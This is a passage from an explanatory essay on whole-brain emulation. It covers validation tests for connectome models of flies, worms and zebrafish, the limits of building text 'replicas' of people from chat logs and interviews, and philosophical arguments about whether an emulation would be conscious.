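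The result walked with lifelike joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm does, so the model can't be right about either animal. The model can walk because signals from the moving legs set off repeating patterns in the worm's neurons, which the trained network learns to turn into steps. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

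For Eon's fly, the team chose the links between the brain and the controllers by hand instead of training them. But in both models, the ability to walk comes from outside the brain.

The strength of any test depends on how often wrong models pass it:

strength = P(pass | faithful) ÷ P(pass | unfaithful)

Suppose a faithful model would walk convincingly 95% of the time, and a wrong one would do so 90% of the time after training. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing a model walk is very weak evidence that it is faithful. If wrong models passed only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 95, and walking would be strong evidence. The sphinx suggests that wrong models can easily pass a walking test, at least when a trained network connects the brain to the legs.

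The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three reviews. The editors called the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers raised some good objections. The most important is that the team never tried the same experiment with shuffled worm wiring or a random network, so the claim that a random network would do as well is still a prediction.

Two reviewers also pointed out that worms' wriggling and flies' walking are both rhythmic. The trained network may have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits, in which case the wiring mattered at least a little. One reviewer suspected that a worm's brain would do much worse at a less repetitive task, such as navigating by sight.

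The same reviewer asked how the team would have known that its model was useless if it had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. Anyone judging a claimed emulation is likely to face this situation, because a model announced as a fly emulation will be based on a fly's brain.

### Forty years of trying with the worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and has had a wiring diagram since 1986. OpenWorm, an open-science project, has been working on a digital worm since 2011. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of 136 neurons to a virtual body and makes the body zigzag towards food. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such models can now reproduce specific behaviours, but no complete emulation exists yet.

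One reason is the missing information described earlier, such as connection strengths and the effects of peptides. Another is that most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes. Their output rises and falls gradually, so a modeller has to know how each cell responds to a whole range of inputs. Researchers can now stimulate chosen neurons well enough that some have proposed measuring the input-output rule of every neuron in the worm, which would fill much of this gap.

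Another reason is that wriggling is easy to reproduce, since a model can do it with many different settings. The Princeton model described earlier did much better on neural activity, but its tests covered how neurons respond to stimulation, not how a worm finds food or learns. Nobody has yet combined accurate neural responses, realistic behaviour and learning in one digital worm.

### A ladder of tests

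Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to help provide one. The tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What a pass suggests | How a wrong model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict recorded activity that played no part in the fitting | The model captures regular patterns in the activity | It extends each neuron's recent activity without knowing the cause |
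| Respond correctly in new situations | It has learned more than the training examples | The new situation resembles the old ones |
| Match the animal when researchers switch neurons on or off | Its causes and effects resemble the brain's | Most switches do nothing, so predicting "no change" scores well |
| Beat the same model with shuffled wiring | The real wiring matters to the result | Shuffling also broke something else |
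| Learn and forget over days as the animal does | Its rules for changing synapses are roughly right | An ordinary learning program picks up the same lesson |
| Match one animal better than its siblings | It captures something about that individual | The animals differ in some obvious way, such as an injury |

A model should pass several of these tests, and its makers should stop adjusting it before testing starts. Ideally, someone else would choose the tests. The Transmitter notes that most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings, which makes it hard to rule out that knowing the answers influenced how the models were built.

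### Predicting a brain's activity

The largest contest of the first kind uses the zebrafish whose brain Janelia, Harvard and Google are mapping. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 of its neurons for two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives about four seconds or four minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute for every neuron. The score is the average difference between each neuron's predicted and recorded brightness, so lower is better.

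*Aster* (2026) reports that the best model designed by people scored 0.0182 when predicting one step (about a second) ahead from four seconds of activity. Aster, an AI research system, produced a model with the same score using 190 times less computing. Another AI system, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), wrote a model that beat all the original entries except when predicting one step ahead.

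A score of 0.0182 is hard to judge on its own. Some scenes activate more neurons than others, which changes the size of the errors. Brains are also partly random, and nobody knows what score a perfect model would get. The best guide is a comparison with very simple rules, such as predicting that each neuron will respond to a scene as it did on average before. When models had only four seconds of activity to work from, just 53 of 120 runs beat this rule at the end of the half minute.

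The models given four minutes of data did better, but the results show that a model can forecast well without being an emulation. One of them predicted each neuron's activity from that neuron's past activity alone, and it did about as well as models that could use the whole brain's activity. It can't be an emulation because it has no connections between its neurons.

A correct model can also fail this kind of test. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) checked this with a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew exactly. When they removed the visual input, the true circuit predicted future activity less accurately than a rule that repeated the recent average, because the circuit goes quiet without input. A tester who leaves out an important input may therefore reject a good model in favor of a worse one.

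### New situations

The team then used an AI system to write models of the simulated fish's 36 neural units. The fish had watched stripes move past its eyes in four combinations, one of which the team left out of the training data. The best model's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods on the combinations used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the one left out. The model captured little of how one group of neurons depended on the group before it, and it included connections within the later group that did not exist in the simulation and served as a kind of memory.

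The AI did much better when it also received the circuit's wiring, without being told how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Its best model performed well on the new combination and recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its errors in estimating one neuron's effect on another were more than 30 times smaller. This is encouraging for connectomics, though a real brain is much harder to model than a noise-free circuit in which researchers can observe every unit.

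Another failure came in September 2026, after the release of the male fly connectome, when programmers posted videos of fly brains apparently playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how some of them worked. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator acknowledged that it had trained too heavily on one track and couldn't play others because it made little use of what it saw.

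The new situation has to differ substantially from what the model has already learned. A fly model that has learned to avoid a shadow from the left may handle one from the right by simple symmetry. A more revealing test would make the fly hungry, chill it by a few degrees, or give it two conflicting signals, such as sugar and a looming shadow.

### Switching neurons and shuffling wires

A model can forecast neural activity well even if it doesn't capture whether one neuron excites another or a third excites both. Researchers can check this by silencing the first neuron in both the animal and the model, then comparing how the second responds.

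A model can score well by predicting that nothing will happen, as in Shiu's largest experiment, so testers should look mainly at the cases in which something did. They should also choose neurons at random. If a model passes 300 random tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). But a fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 10 billion pairs. If the tests involved switching off pairs, a model with a 1% failure rate would still get the effect wrong for nearly 100 million of them.

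A separate test shuffles the wiring to see whether the model's behavior depends on the connectome. Shiu's model passed this test on its response to sugar. Nobody has published this comparison for Eon's fly. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected in the same way might produce a walking fly.

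Comparing a model with a shuffled version of its wiring matters most when the model is trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain as the fixed structure of a controller for a virtual body. To learn how much the real wiring helps in such a system, researchers have to train a shuffled version in the same way and for the same length of time. They should also keep the number of connections and the balance of excitation and inhibition the same. Otherwise the shuffled version might perform worse only because its activity died out or grew out of control, as in a seizure.

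Even if a model with the real wiring outperforms a randomly wired one in a fair comparison, this shows only that the real wiring is better than random wiring. A map with a tenth of its connections wrong might also outperform the random one easily. A harder test is to shuffle connections only among neurons of the same type, which would show whether the model needs the exact wiring or only the general pattern of connections between types.

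### Learning and individuality

A real fly can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock and still remember the next day, but Eon's simulated fly can't. To test a model that does learn, researchers could train it and a group of real flies with the same smells and shocks, then compare them over several days.

An ordinary machine-learning program could also learn to avoid a smell, so the details of how a model learns matter more than its final score. Real flies remember much longer when their training sessions are spaced out than when the same sessions run back to back. They also forget at a certain rate, and learning changes some of their synapses but not others. A model that reproduced all of this without being fitted to those results would be hard to dismiss. Such tests need a lot of computing. At the speed of Shiu's model on a single processor thread, simulating one day of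 a fly's life would take 300 days.

To test whether models capture differences between individuals, researchers could record the habits of 20 flies, scan their brains and build a model from each. Someone who didn't know which model came from which fly would then try to match them. Random guessing would get one right on average, and five or more only about once in 270 attempts. The flies should be genetically identical and of the same sex and age, since otherwise the matcher might succeed just by recognizing a model's sex, for example. Five correct matches would be good evidence that the models captured something individual, though it might be as limited as a tendency to turn left.

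### A memory that nobody recorded

Most of these tests are impossible for an emulation of a particular person, because scanning destroys the original brain. Nobody could stimulate the same neuron in the brain and the emulation and compare the results. But people can talk, so testers could ask the emulation about something that only the person's brain contained.

Testers could ask the emulation about memories that don't appear in any diary, photograph or message. For example, a woman could bury several small objects before she dies and tell nobody where they are. After her brain has been scanned, testers would ask the emulation where to dig. She should leave her phone at home when she buries the objects, since it might record her location. To test older memories, a childhood friend could ask what the two of them called their den when they were nine, and keep the answer to herself until the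 emulation had replied.

The answers must also be hard to guess. Suppose there are 20 questions, and someone who knew the woman well would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each answer. That person would get two right on average, and would get eight or more right only about once in 2,400 attempts.

People forget things, so a group of living volunteers should take a similar test for comparison. A good emulation would say "I don't remember" about as often as the volunteers do. If it gave confident, detailed but wrong answers instead, it would look more like the diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

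Passing the test would be very strong evidence that the preserved brain still held memories and that the scan had captured them, because the answers couldn't have come from anywhere else. It would not prove that the model was an emulation, because software might one day decode some memories directly from a scan and give them to a chatbot, which could then pass without reproducing how the woman's brain worked. To rule this out, testers would need to look inside the model, for instance by disabling the simulated hippocampus and checking whether the model's memory was impaired like that of a patient with hippocampal damage.

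Even a real emulation could pass the test and still be badly wrong in other ways. It might give the location of every buried object but lack the woman's patience, sense of humour or affection for her husband. It might pass on the first day and deteriorate over the next year as small errors in its learning rules built up. Her family could judge some of this, and recordings from her life could help, but nobody could find out exactly what she would have done next. The best evidence on whether the emulation would keep behaving as she would have would come from animals, if the same methods had already produced models that behaved like particular animals for months.

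## Whether chat logs could replace a brain scan

Nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it, but most people already leave behind years of messages, emails and recordings. Some enthusiasts propose using these records to build text-based replicas, which are meant to answer as the person would. A replica runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Replicas cost little to build, and the best ones predict many of a person's opinions fairly well. But they are simulations rather than emulations, and a typical log contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it.

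### Sideloading

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes one detailed version of the idea. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die makes a model of himself to help his son.

Alexey Turchin tried the method on himself. He wrote a book-length prompt, which is text that a language model reads before it answers. The prompt starts with the facts that best predict his behaviour, such as his age, birthplace and native language, and includes about 30 rules for imitating him. Other files contain 15 years of diaries and samples of his chats. He questioned the replica, added facts or rules wherever it went wrong, and repeated the process.

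After about a month, Turchin estimated that the replica was 70% accurate on the facts of his life but only 20% accurate on his manner. It had almost no original ideas. He also estimated that he had written down about a tenth of the memories he could put into words. These are one man's rough ratings of his own replica. He used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

The replica was more vulgar than Turchin and invented crude memories, apparently because the model relied on stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. When the questions got difficult, it sometimes stopped imitating him and answered like an ordinary AI assistant, with knowledge he doesn't have.

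Other replicas imitate the dead. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes one whose makers collected 2,000 pages of Kiriluk's private messages, 1,300 pages of his scientific writing, and his mother's memories of him. The replica has goals and remembers its conversations. The app Replika at first centred on a chatbot that imitated Roman Mazurenko. According to *Sideloading*, the company later switched to AI girlfriends and disconnected the chatbot.

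Turchin calls sideloading the only immortality technology that already works, but on a scale of how likely the result is to be him, he ranks it near the bottom, just above a clone. He hopes a future superintelligent AI could use his replica as the starting point for something much better. That would work only if his files contained enough information about him.

### How much a log can contain

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the invented childhood memory in their diary example to an "information bottleneck". A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the brain that wrote it. If *B* is the brain and *L* is the log, then

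I(B; L) ≤ H(L)

where *H(L)* is the amount of information in the log and *I(B; L)* is the amount it reveals about the brain. A log can't reveal more than it contains. Twenty bits, for example, can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, however cleverly someone analyses them. A language model can add what it has learned about people in general, but anything peculiar to the writer has to come from the log.

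The table compares several records with what a brain could hold. The lifetime figures assume 80 years with 16 waking hours a day, and the last two rows repeat the earlier estimates for 100 trillion synapses.

| Record | Most it could contain |
|---|---|
| A million words of messages, at 10 bits a word | 1.25 megabytes |
| A lifetime of deliberate behaviour, at 10 bits a second | 2.1 gigabytes |
| A lifetime of every muscle twitch | 1.3 terabytes |
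| The strengths of a brain's synapses | 59 terabytes |
| Which neuron each synapse connects to | 450 terabytes |

Ten bits a word is a high estimate, because English is predictable. A reader can often guess the next letter, so each letter adds only about one bit of information.

The rate of 10 bits a second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). An advanced typist types two words a second, with about five letters per word and one bit per letter, which makes 10 bits a second. Other skills give similar rates. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise it first, and one champion took in 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Some rates are higher, such as 39 bits a second for speech, but that rate would raise the lifetime total to only about 8 gigabytes.

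Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a much higher rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published comment in which he and a colleague argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But Sauerbrei found the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which make up most of what a chat log records.

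Even a perfect record of a person's movements would contain too little information to replace a brain scan. In the blog post *How many persons can there be* (2012), Anders Sandberg calculates that moving all of the body's roughly 639 muscles ten times a second would produce a few kilobits a second. Over a lifetime, that adds up to the 1.3 terabytes in the table, about a forty-fourth of the figure for synaptic strengths. Real movements also repeat constantly, and a repeated movement, such as a friend's familiar nervous laugh, reveals very little new.

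Video takes up far more space, but most of it shows the surroundings rather than the person. *Behavior cloning for alignment and immortality* suggests training AI to imitate people from video filmed from their own point of view. A commenter who works on sideloading objected that most video contains so little information that a written description could replace it. Recording everything a person saw and heard would not be enough either. Sandberg points out that two programs can receive the same input and store different things, and the same is true of two people at the same concert.

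Sandberg also estimates how much information it would take to pick out one brain. He considers every way of placing a thousand trillion connections among 100 billion neurons, and counts two brains as the same person if they share 90% of their connections. Picking out one person still takes 20 petabits (2.5 million gigabytes). At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 60 million years to reveal that much.

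That figure is probably far too high, because almost none of those wirings would work as brains. Human brains develop according to a common plan, so telling one from another should take fewer bits, though nobody knows how many fewer.

### What never reaches the log

Very different brains could produce the same chat log, just as very different settings produced the same rhythm in the model lobster circuit. For example, a woman might send her brother the same birthday messages whether she has forgiven him or only stopped arguing with him.

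People also choose what to write. They complain to one friend and reassure another, and their public posts may show only how they want to appear. *Sideloading* acknowledges that many of the most important events in a life happen in private, in someone's thoughts, or long before the person starts recording anything.

Much of what a brain stores never becomes text. A cyclist can't write down how she keeps her balance, and she may recognise her father's footsteps on the stairs without being able to describe them. A replica built from her chat logs could describe her fear of dogs without having anything like the reaction that makes her cross the street.

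### How much information makes someone different

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a good case for optimism. Most synaptic detail may have little to do with who someone is. Brains can tolerate a lot of damage, and patients who lose the use of a hemisphere in epilepsy surgery typically recover well. The information that distinguishes one person from another might therefore be a tiny fraction of what the brain contains.

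The essay cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. He tested how much people remembered from reading and from looking at pictures, and concluded that they store about two bits a second. Over 70 years, after subtracting what they forget, that comes to 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes.

If Landauer was right, the information bound is much less of an obstacle. A lifetime of deliberate behaviour could contain 12 times as much information as the person remembers, but nobody has such a complete record. A million words would cover less than 1% of Landauer's total, even if nothing in them was repeated. His tests also measured only what people consciously learn, and Sandberg objects that this leaves out much of what makes them who they are.

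Gwern also notes that engineers can often shrink an artificial neural network enormously without making it much worse, which suggests that a brain might have a much simpler equivalent. But the engineers start with the large network and can test it as often as they like. Doing the same for a brain would mean scanning it first and then simplifying the model.

Another argument is that the language model already contains most of what is needed. A comment on *The case for lifelogging as life extension* suggests that much of the brain is a learned model of the world and the body, and that healthy people all share this model. The log would only have to supply the differences between people, and a person's genome could supply some of those. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in thousands of human traits to genes, and Sandberg estimates that a person's genetic differences from a standard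 human genome take up only about 20 megabytes.

A language model can best infer what chat logs leave out when it involves traits that tend to go together. If a man's messages show that he is 70, devout and a retired farmer, the model can make good guesses about many of his opinions. It can't infer the name of his first dog from those traits, and its general knowledge may make a wrong answer harder to spot, because it will probably suggest a popular dog name.

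Gwern answers that a memory the person can hardly recall may not matter much, and that an important one should leave visible effects. If childhood abuse left a man unable to form relationships, the log needs to show only that he never formed any. This is reasonable if the replica only has to predict that he will stay single. But shyness, grief or lack of interest could produce the same history, and he would respond to a kind stranger differently in each case.

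People who are still alive can also answer questions, and their answers usually reveal more than passive logs. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, while a hundred messages saying "running late" reveal one habit. But at 10 bits a second, conveying Landauer's 175 megabytes would take about 13 years of eight-hour days, even if no answer repeated information from another. An interviewer also has to think of the right questions, and the person has to be able to put the answers into words.

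### Testing replicas of living people

Researchers can test a replica by comparing its answers with those of the person it imitates. Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). Each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' circumstances and attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money.

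Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. They gave the same survey answers only 79.5% of the time. Researchers can't reasonably expect a replica to predict people's answers better than those people repeat them, so they often divide the replica's accuracy by the person's consistency. The original 2024 analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported that this relative accuracy was 85% for replicas given the interviews.

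A revised version of the paper repeats the analysis with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the model's survey results, with each accuracy also divided by 79.5%.

| How the answer was predicted | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Replica given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
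| Replica given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always choosing the most popular answer scores 75% without any information about the individual, so a relative accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds. A better measure is how much of the gap between the demographic score of 60.4% and the person's own 79.5% the replica closes. The interview and survey together closed about 65% of it. This is an achievement, and it shows that replicas can do more than repeat stereotypes.

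Part of the gain came from retrieving answers already in the interviews. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

The newer model, Opus 5.5, was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, but the improvement was almost as large for replicas that had only demographic facts. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to be better at predicting people in general, but not much better at learning about a particular person from an interview. More interview material didn't help much either. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

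The interviews didn't help predict people's choices in economic games involving money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The replicas tended to choose more rationally than people did, and adding more personal information in the study didn't correct this.

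Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and the paper reports the failures in detail.

### Weaker results on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger set of tests, which found much less benefit from personal information. The tests used replicas of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences for a public collection called Twin-2K-500. In an earlier test on that collection, replicas reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). But that test didn't compare them with replicas that had only demographic facts.

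Peng and colleagues made that comparison. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. They scored each replica's answer by how close it was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica chose 6, the replica scored 0.83.

Replicas given all 500 answers had an average accuracy of 0.748, which was not significantly different from the 0.746 for replicas given only demographic facts. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

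The fuller replicas were somewhat better at ranking people than replicas given only demographic facts. Their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15. A replica can improve at ranking without getting closer to the right answers. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic replicas might answer 3 for both, while fuller replicas might answer 3 and 5. The fuller replicas have the order right, but every answer in both sets is off by one.

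The two projects probably got different results mainly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues tested attitudes and circumstances that the interviews often touched on, and some of their replicas had also been given the person's other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar subjects. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and its best correlation was still only 0.23. Replicas seem to do well only when a question is close to something in their records, as the diary example would lead us to expect.

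### Who is judging?

Questionnaires test only part of what relatives would want from a replica. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human. An invented character can seem human without resembling any real person. Brunet also argues that a replica's quality depends on who judges it, since a spouse will notice things a stranger can't.

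He proposes a score for tests in which a judge has to tell the person from the replica:

score = 1 − |2a − 1|

where *a* is the share of correct choices. If strangers are right half the time, they are only guessing, and the replica scores 1. If the man's wife is right 90% of the time, the same replica scores 0.2. In one experiment that *Sideloading* mentions, researchers trained GPT-3 to answer like the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell his real answers from the model's more often than chance, but ordinary readers couldn't.

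Brunet expects replicas to have the most trouble with people who know the original well and talk to the replica for a long time. A person changes in response to events, some of which have consequences nobody can undo, but a replica's owner can restore yesterday's version. He also argues that a good replica shouldn't always give the same answer, because the person wouldn't. The Opus 5.5 replicas fail this test because they repeated their own answers much more consistently than the participants did.

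### What better models could not fix

Future language models will probably imitate people better, but they can't recover a memory that isn't in the records and can't be inferred from them. A replica of the woman who buried objects without telling anyone would have to guess where they were, whereas an emulation might remember. The replica might not even detect the omission, because the log would look the same whether nothing happened or nobody wrote it down.

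Matching answers also don't show that the answers have the same causes. In the study by Park and colleagues, a fairly simple statistical method called boosted decision trees predicted survey answers with 72.6% accuracy, almost exactly as well as the best Opus 5.5 replica. The trees did this by learning which answers tend to go together, without containing a participant's childhood memories or reasoning as she did.

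Someone who only wants comforting conversations with a replica of her mother may not care whether it reproduces the causes of what her mother wrote. Those causes matter when a conversation turns to something the chat log never covered. If her mother never wrote about serious illness, the model has to predict her reaction from the rest of the log and from how people generally react. Her mother might have reacted quite differently, and nobody could check. Even if the replica matched her mother's psychology perfectly, it would still be an open question whether it was her mother.

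### Using logs alongside a scan

Logs could be much more useful if the brain survived. In *The case for lifelogging as life extension*, Matthew Barnett suggests using logs to "fill in the blanks" in a preserved brain, for instance after Alzheimer's disease has destroyed memories. Turchin proposes using a replica to check the memories of someone restored from cryopreservation.

If a builder used a diary to fill in a forgotten holiday, the emulation might know about the holiday only as a reader of the diary does, rather than remember it. The builder should at least keep a list of such additions, so that the emulation and its family could tell them from memories that came from the brain.

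Logs couldn't set the model's trillions of synapses, but they could help set a few parameters that may affect the whole brain, such as how strongly dopamine acts or how easily neurons fire. Choosing one of 100 levels for each of ten such parameters takes about 66 bits. Builders could adjust them until the emulation spoke at the person's usual speed and got annoyed about as easily as she did in old recordings. Several combinations might fit equally well, but the recordings would rule out many others.

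Builders should set aside part of the log before they begin and use it only to check the finished emulation. For example, they could use a letter about a family argument in 1998 to check whether the emulation remembers the argument, provided nobody had used the letter to build it.

Gwern ranks chat logs as the most useful kind of writing to keep, ahead of other personal writing and email. Ten minutes of diary-writing a day for 60 years would take nearly 4,000 hours and produce less than two megabytes. Records made before the person started talking to a replica may be the most reliable. *Sideloading* warns that chatbots can give people false memories and that someone who spends months correcting a replica may begin to talk like it.

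## Whether an emulation would be conscious

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to feel pain or taste coffee. An emulation could remember a woman's childhood, keep her habits and comfort her children, yet feel nothing. A neuroscientist who only wants a working model of a brain may not care whether it is conscious, but someone who hopes to wake up as the emulation has to care, because if it felt nothing, none of her experience would continue in it, however closely it behaved like her.

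Tests of behaviour and neural activity can't settle the matter, because people disagree about what consciousness depends on. (Philosophers in this debate usually call even an emulation a "simulation".)

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a man's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They go on until he has no neurons left. (Some people also propose gradual replacement as a way to remain the same person, which is a separate question.)

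Suppose a man's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips while he is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Suppose also that a fully silicon version of him would feel nothing. His experience might vanish all at once when a particular chip goes in, but it would be strange for a law of nature to work so abruptly. Or it might fade. Halfway through, he might see only pale pink and feel only a slight twinge, while sincerely insisting that the uniforms are bright red and his head is pounding. He would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that his experience never fades.

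A second version deals with the idea that a silicon brain would be conscious but have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the man saw red. If surgeons replaced a tenth of his brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to change the colour by a noticeable amount. They could install the chips for that step alongside the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch would change the colour he saw when he looked at an apple, yet he could stare at it and notice nothing, because his brain would process the apple the same way throughout.

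The argument rests on three premises:

1. A chip can do everything a neuron does that affects the rest of the brain.
2. What a person believes and notices depends on that processing, so the chips don't change it.
3. A rational person who is paying attention can't be badly wrong about his own experience.

People who think consciousness depends on the brain's material usually deny the last one. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If the material matters, the man's experience will change, and he might not notice. People do sometimes miss large changes, and some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients have impaired reasoning, whereas the man with the chips is thinking clearly and paying full attention.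 That is a good answer, but all the evidence that clear-headed people judge their experience correctly comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. The two sides disagree about whether the same holds for a brain that is half silicon.

Other critics doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job at all. Seth points to nitric oxide, a signalling molecule. It drifts freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism.

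These difficulties don't refute the argument's conclusion, which applies only to copies that work like the original. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the conclusion is compatible even with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could work that way. For an emulation, the difficulties are mainly a reason to include more detail. A model that tracked nitric oxide would need something like level 6 of the 2008 ladder, which covers the concentrations of small molecules.

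### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. Questions arrive in Chinese, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. His answers could convince a native speaker that he knows Chinese, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

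Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man runs this program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, just as a computer model of a storm produces no rain, a program that copies the pattern of the brain's activity lacks the brain's causal power to produce a mind.

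The usual reply is that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system and not the man, just as no single neuron in a brain understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole system and operate the pipes in his imagination, and he still wouldn't understand. But no one who has ever lived could keep track of 86 billion neurons in his head, so our intuitions about a man who could are weak evidence. Chalmers also points out that brains are conscious, even though it seems unlikely that a mass of neurons would be.

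In a later book, Searle imagined a patient who loses his sight as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horrified thought, since every chip and every remaining neuron is doing what it would do in someone who sees normally.

The comparison with storms also has an obvious weakness. A simulated calculator really adds, and an emulated Atari lets you play the game, as a commenter notes in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. Seth accepts that simulating a computation is the same as carrying it out. These examples don't settle the remaining question of whether consciousness is more like adding or more like getting wet.

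In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to define what software would have to share with a brain. A connectome stored on a disk doesn't qualify, and neither does a film of brain activity, because changing one part of the film has no effect on what happens next. A running emulation might qualify, if physical states inside the computer affect one another in the same pattern as the brain's states. They prove that if consciousness depends only on this pattern, anything with the same pattern has the same consciousness. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because sceptics must then identify what the software lacks, which two theories do.

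### Is the hardware what counts?

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on physical cause and effect inside a system. A number called Φ (phi) measures this. To calculate it, one imagines cutting the system where the cut does the least damage and works out how much this changes the way the parts constrain one another's past and future states. If the cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and, under the theory, the system as a whole is not conscious.

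According to the theory in Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* (2014), when possible conscious systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. In one of their examples, five small groups of parts each have a Φ of 0.19, while all the groups together have only 0.03, so there are five tiny minds and no large one. They suspect that a computer would break up in a similar way whatever program it ran, because each transistor directly affects only a few others. Simulating a brain with a high Φ wouldn't change this, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer.

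The mismatch is clear in the kind of cluster that might run a human emulation. Each of 100,000 processors would have to calculate the states of about 860,000 neurons. Two neurons that excite each other in the model would be numbers in memory, not connected pieces of hardware.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to a very simple computer that perfectly simulates another small system. According to IIT, the two differ in experience even though they do the same thing, whatever the simulated system does. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a real brain or a supercomputer, so the conclusion about a human emulation is an extrapolation.

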